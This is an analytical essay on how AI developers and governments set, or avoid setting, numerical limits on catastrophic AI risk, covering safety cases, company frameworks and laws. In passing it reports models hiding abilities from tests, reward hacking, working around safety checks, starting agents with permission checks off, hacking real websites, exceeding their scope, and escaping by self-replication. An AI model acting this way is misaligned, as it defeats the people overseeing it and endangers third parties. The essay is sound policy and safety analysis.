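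They illustrate this with a forecasting tournament in late 2022, in which AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%.

A good track record doesn't show whose estimate of a tiny risk is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score higher. Someone can therefore predict elections very well and still misjudge tiny risks by a factor of 10,000.

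*'Dissolving' AI Risk* tries to improve the estimates, but its results support their complaint. It uses a survey of 42 people who estimated the probabilities of steps like Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe once somebody builds one. The essay instead models how widely the answers vary, and reports a best estimate of 1.6%. This is lower because one very unlikely step is enough to make the whole chain unlikely, so most plausible combinations of answers give a low risk. But a limit on expected harm depends on the average risk. For example, if there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the risk is probably low, but the average is 5.9%.

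*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a practical reply to this kind of scepticism by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. Decision-makers have to work with rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Littlewood and Strigini likewise defend using probabilities in engineering, partly because these can show how little reason there is for confidence. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay questioned how they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

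Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that the estimates are unreliable, but whether that counts for or against restricting AI depends on who has the burden of proof. They put it on people who want restrictions, since a government needs a justification that citizens can examine before it limits their freedom. Aviation regulators put it on the manufacturer, because passengers bear the risk. Under that kind of rule, unreliable estimates count against release. Spread evenly to 2100, the experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year and the forecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000. Both are far above one in a million, and HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 lies between them, so the forecasts can't show that AI meets even the loosest of the borrowed limits.

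### Working without a reliable number

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers divide a broad claim into smaller ones that others can check. For a drug-discovery robot, they might claim that it can use only the chemicals in its store, that software outside its control blocks dangerous mixtures, and that nothing leaves the laboratory without a person's approval. The evidence could include an inventory, attempts to get past the block, and approval records. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) also says that claims of dependability must be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect.

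AI companies have begun to use safety cases, which suit this problem better than a bare percentage because critics can see which claim to dispute. A developer can also use one to argue that a system couldn't do much harm even if it were misaligned. But there is still a limit to how small a probability a safety case can demonstrate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calls for a formal treatment of how confident people are in such claims. Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that a system's chance of failure is below one in a million. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail if that claim is wrong, which makes the overall chance of failure about 1%.

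The evidence can be weak as well. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that developers' assessments of their models' alignment are less reliable than they claim, partly because models probably recognise the tests and could deliberately hide abilities. Li and colleagues recommend reporting each test's results together with how easily models recognise the test.

Structured expert judgement collects opinions more carefully by questioning specialists separately, scoring them on questions with known answers, and giving more weight to those who judge their own uncertainty well. This could help with parts of the problem, such as estimating whether an attacker could get past a particular safeguard. It can't validate a claimed probability of one in a million, because that would take millions of scoring questions.

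A regulator could also set limits on precursors, which are events that would probably come before a catastrophe and happen often enough to measure, such as an agent leaving its authorised target, falsifying its records or copying itself. Three thousand realistic runs without a given precursor would support a limit of 1 in 1,000 on it. A system like GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exceeded its scope in OpenAI's tests, would fail immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of measurable milestones because forecasters can build a track record on them.

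Multiplying such limits together would be a mistake without good evidence that the precursors are independent. If a catastrophe required three precursors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the combined chance would be one in a billion if they were independent, but it could be 1 in 1,000 if they shared a cause. The rule-breaking in the Hugging Face attack, for example, mostly had a single cause, the agents' worry about the scorer. Developers might also train a model until the measured behaviour disappears but leave its cause in place, as in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment.

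Monitoring real use avoids some of the trouble with tests because the conditions are real. A developer could release a system to a few users with limited access and extend that access as the system builds up a record of operating without failures. This works only if early failures are small enough to survive. For software that nobody can validate to the required level, Littlewood and Strigini saw the choice as deploying it with limited confidence or not deploying it. They later added that a society could also accept a looser requirement, at least at first. They said this would be a political decision about acceptable risk, and that engineers shouldn't disguise it by claiming more than their evidence can prove.

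## What risk limits do AI developers and governments use?

Regulators of factories and aircraft have published numerical limits on the acceptable risk of catastrophe, but AI companies and governments have mostly avoided doing so for AI. The leading developers' policies and the main AI laws describe dangerous abilities or terrible outcomes, but don't give a maximum probability for those outcomes.

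### Abilities are easier to test than risk

A company with a risk threshold might require that a new model add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. A company with a capability threshold would ask whether the model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and would add safeguards or stop if it could. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a threshold much like this. Governments also use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

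Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled of the three. A company that commits to a limit in advance can't as easily decide a risk is acceptable after learning how large it is. It also stays free to replace one safeguard with a better one. But the limit is only as reliable as the risk estimate, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safety should cost, and how cautious to be when these things are uncertain.

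They therefore recommend that companies choose risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Risk estimates could play a bigger part if they become more reliable. In their view, regulators, rather than companies, have the most legitimacy to set the limits. As of 2024, the closest thing they had found to a company's risk threshold was Google's 2018 promise to go ahead with a risky application only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. They call this threshold very vague.

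To see how a risk threshold could help set a capability threshold, suppose a company will accept at most 0.001 extra biological attacks a year. A simple model of the risk is

extra attacks per year = groups that try × share that get the model's help × increase in their chance of success

If five groups try each year and 20% get past the safeguards, the model helps an average of one group a year. It is allowed to raise that group's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little for a realistic trial with volunteers to detect. If better safeguards cut the share to 1%, the allowed increase rises to 2 percentage points. The right capability threshold therefore depends on the safeguards, and a company that sets one without estimating the other figures doesn't know how much risk it is accepting.

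A capability threshold limits the damage a misaligned model could do. A developer can put off estimating how likely a model is to be misaligned until the model is strong enough to be dangerous. The developer then has to make an argument about the model's goals, which ordinary testing can't settle.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises the 16 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to say which risks they would find intolerable. It covers eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy and deception, and recommends aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds because the data are so limited. This is sensible for dangers that show up in small accidents, since a company can tighten a threshold after a near miss, but it is less reassuring for extinction, where there might be no chance to correct a bad threshold.

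### Twelve company frameworks

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. That month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

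Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Companies typically addressed loss of control by describing research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Several also judged their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

These scores measure written promises, so a careless company could outscore a careful one by writing a better document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both this limitation and the judgement involved in scoring. They work for SaferAI, whose own proposals they used as the benchmark. Still, the finding on risk tolerance is easy to check by looking for a stated limit in each framework.

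One company, xAI, set a numerical limit on something close to misalignment. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI said that to be deployed, a model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check this, which most frameworks don't allow. But xAI offered no calculation linking the rate of lying on the test to a probability of catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine one that would make a 49% rate reassuring.

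In the 2025 versions of its framework, Google DeepMind assesses whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough to undermine human control. If the company can't rule this out, it suggests having automated monitors check the model's written reasoning, at least until a model can do harm without revealing it there. The framework doesn't specify a permitted probability of losing control.

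OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it gives no maximum probability for these harms. OpenAI set formal capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It listed self-replication as a subject for further research, without a formal threshold.

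### What Anthropic promises about misalignment

Anthropic's policy deals with misalignment most directly. Its threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The concern is that such a system could make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely through sabotage, such as interfering with the training of its successors.

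At that point, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its systems won't do this. For a weak model, the argument can rest mostly on what the model cannot do. For more capable models, it should also draw on monitoring, restrictions, and evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage people. Neither the threshold nor the standard of argument includes a number, so two reviewers could read the policy correctly and still disagree about whether an argument is strong.

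Anthropic also doesn't commit to meeting this standard if other developers don't. It recommends the standard for the whole industry and expects to follow it. Its own firm plan is to publish regular Risk Reports that describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk.

This is weaker than the original policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The company now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That could be true, but if every company reasons this way, none will stop. Anthropic partly answers this by promising that if it has a significant lead in building highly capable models, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that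 the catastrophic risk is contained.

Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report and on any release that depends on it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that competitors would create anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve the report. Otherwise, both decision-makers work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic plans to use outside reviewers, but the policy requires them only in some cases and doesn't give them a veto.

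### What "very low" and "low" mean

Anthropic (2026) says on its website that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but they express the overall ratings in words. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave almost the same rating in February. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low", but higher than for earlier models. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating to "low".

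None of these ratings comes with a probability, so nobody can compare them with 1 in 10,000 or one in a million. The February report prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a very large amount, such as 50% or more. That is a relative increase, which could mean going from 2% to 3% or from one in a million to 1.5 in a million. The percentage describes how bad the sabotage would be, not what probability of sabotage Anthropic would accept.

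Anthropic's August 2026 report came closer to a calculation. The online explainer *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* describes how the company divided misalignment into kinds, and expressed the expected harm from each as

chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then rated most of these factors in words too. For misalignment that it already knows about, it rated the chance as high, because it has seen examples, and the other two factors as low. Suppose the harm factor is the chance of a catastrophe. If "low" means 1 in 10 for both factors, the product is about 1 in 100. If "low" means 1 in 1,000, it is about 1 in a million. The formula helps show where critics disagree with Anthropic, but it doesn't produce a number that anyone could hold the company to.

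The ratings also depend on the claim that Anthropic's models can't yet hide much from its monitoring. If that is right, seeing no sign of serious misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the claim for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. He points to a cybersecurity evaluation in which, by his account, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked three real websites. Anthropic didn't notice until OpenAI's incident prompted it to look back.

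Incidents like this led to the change from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. That is a good reason, since a small chance of being badly wrong can account for most of the expected harm. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 anyway, and outsiders can't tell how much of its risk tolerance the change used up. The policy has the company explain why the benefits justify the risk, but doesn't tie each rating to a decision.

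The September system card reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, or starting other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks and had no independent goal. A limit on the frequency of this misbehaviour would be easy to state and check, but it would apply only to cases that the monitors can detect.

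AI companies can also change a capability threshold when a model is about to cross it. thezvi expects them to rewrite or get around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing one. He thinks they have mostly made good release decisions so far, but would like them to honour their commitments even when a rule seems silly, because a company in a hurry will always find reasons for an exception. This is also a reason to state a tolerated probability, since a company would have to loosen it in public.

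### Self-replication

Anthropic treats self-replication as one of eight ways a misaligned model could help cause a catastrophe. The model would copy its weights out of the company's computers and run itself elsewhere. Anthropic's February report counts the model's apparent lack of inclination to escape and the company's monitoring as moderate protections. It adds that Anthropic would probably detect an attempt and that the stakes would be limited. thezvi isn't convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from escaping, and sees no reason to assume that an escape by the company's best internal model would do little harm.

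Both discuss a private model that has to steal its own weights. The successful replicators in the Palisade and Toronto experiments used open-weight models. Security at Anthropic would not stop someone from building a worm out of an open-weight model.

### What the law adds

GovAI, a research centre, notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act build on company frameworks. The laws have mostly kept the companies' approach.

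California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer whose framework sets no probability limit can't be fined for exceeding one. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A self-replicating model that escaped could fall under the last category.

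New York's legislature originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in the RAISE Act it passed in 2025. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

In Europe, developers of the most powerful general models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Under the code, they set acceptance criteria for each serious risk, including loss of control. The criteria are normally measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on a model's abilities, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Developers must allow a safety margin and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. This is stricter than publishing a framework, because the EU's AI Office can question the criteria. But the company still chooses the tiers, and the code doesn't require it to state a probability.

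| Text | Harm it describes | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | None |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | None |
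| EU Code of Practice | Serious risks that the developer must identify, including loss of control | None; the developer sets the criteria |

The middle column shows why Anthropic needs a separate compliance document for California and the EU. An incident that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under California's definition but would fall far short of the definition in Anthropic's own policy.

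HSE's rule for British industrial sites also uses 50 deaths, but adds a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year. California's definition specifies only the harm, and developers decide how likely it must be before the risk counts as material. One company could put the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, and both could describe the risk in their frameworks and release their models.

### The narrow systems these rules miss

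Most of these rules apply only to general systems. California's law covers models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations and designed for general use. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's guidance lists a chess-playing model trained with 10²⁴ operations as an example of one that isn't general-purpose. Koessler and colleagues also limit their proposals to highly capable general-purpose AI.

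The definitions sensibly leave out chess engines, but they also leave out biological design tools. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under a quarter of the European figure and about a forty-fifth of the Californian one. Even if it used more computation, neither law would cover it if it still only handled DNA.

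President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 is about 20 times above that threshold, so the rule would have covered it if President Trump had not revoked the order in January 2025. The rule only required developers to report on their models, but the government would have learned from those reports which tools existed and how their developers had tested them.

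A small language model can also fall outside the rules because, although it is general, training it takes too little compute. By the same estimate, a model the size of Palisade's best replicator, which has 27 billion parameters, would need over 600 trillion tokens of training to reach California's threshold and about 60 trillion to reach the European one. However, the European Commission can also designate a smaller general model as a systemic risk.

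| System | EU rules for general models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine or AlphaFold | No | No |
| Evo 2 | Probably not | No |
| Open-weight language model with 27 billion parameters | Only with a lot of training, or if the Commission designates it | In practice, no |
| Billing assistant built on a leading general model | Yes, through the model's developer | Yes, through the model's developer |
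| Nuclear warning system | No | No |

Other parts of the AI Act do cover narrow systems. Software that recommends drug doses could count as high-risk AI if it is a medical device. As Koessler and colleagues point out, the developer of a high-risk system must reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". The requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, and they also set no numerical limit. They mainly protect patients, workers and others whom a particular product might harm, so they wouldn't necessarily require anyone to calculate the chance that a product contributes to a pandemic.

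The Act also exempts AI built solely for scientific research, which could cover many biological design tools, and AI for purely military use, which would cover a nuclear warning system. The first exemption is meant to encourage research, and the second exists because the EU has little authority over its members' armed forces. But an engineered pandemic and an accidental nuclear war are the two most direct ways a narrow system could contribute to a catastrophe.

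A capability threshold could include biological design tools without covering chess engines. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use an AI system in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Regulators could apply the same test to a protein model, whatever its size or the number of tasks it can do. Anthropic can apply the threshold only to its own models, not to biological tools that others release.
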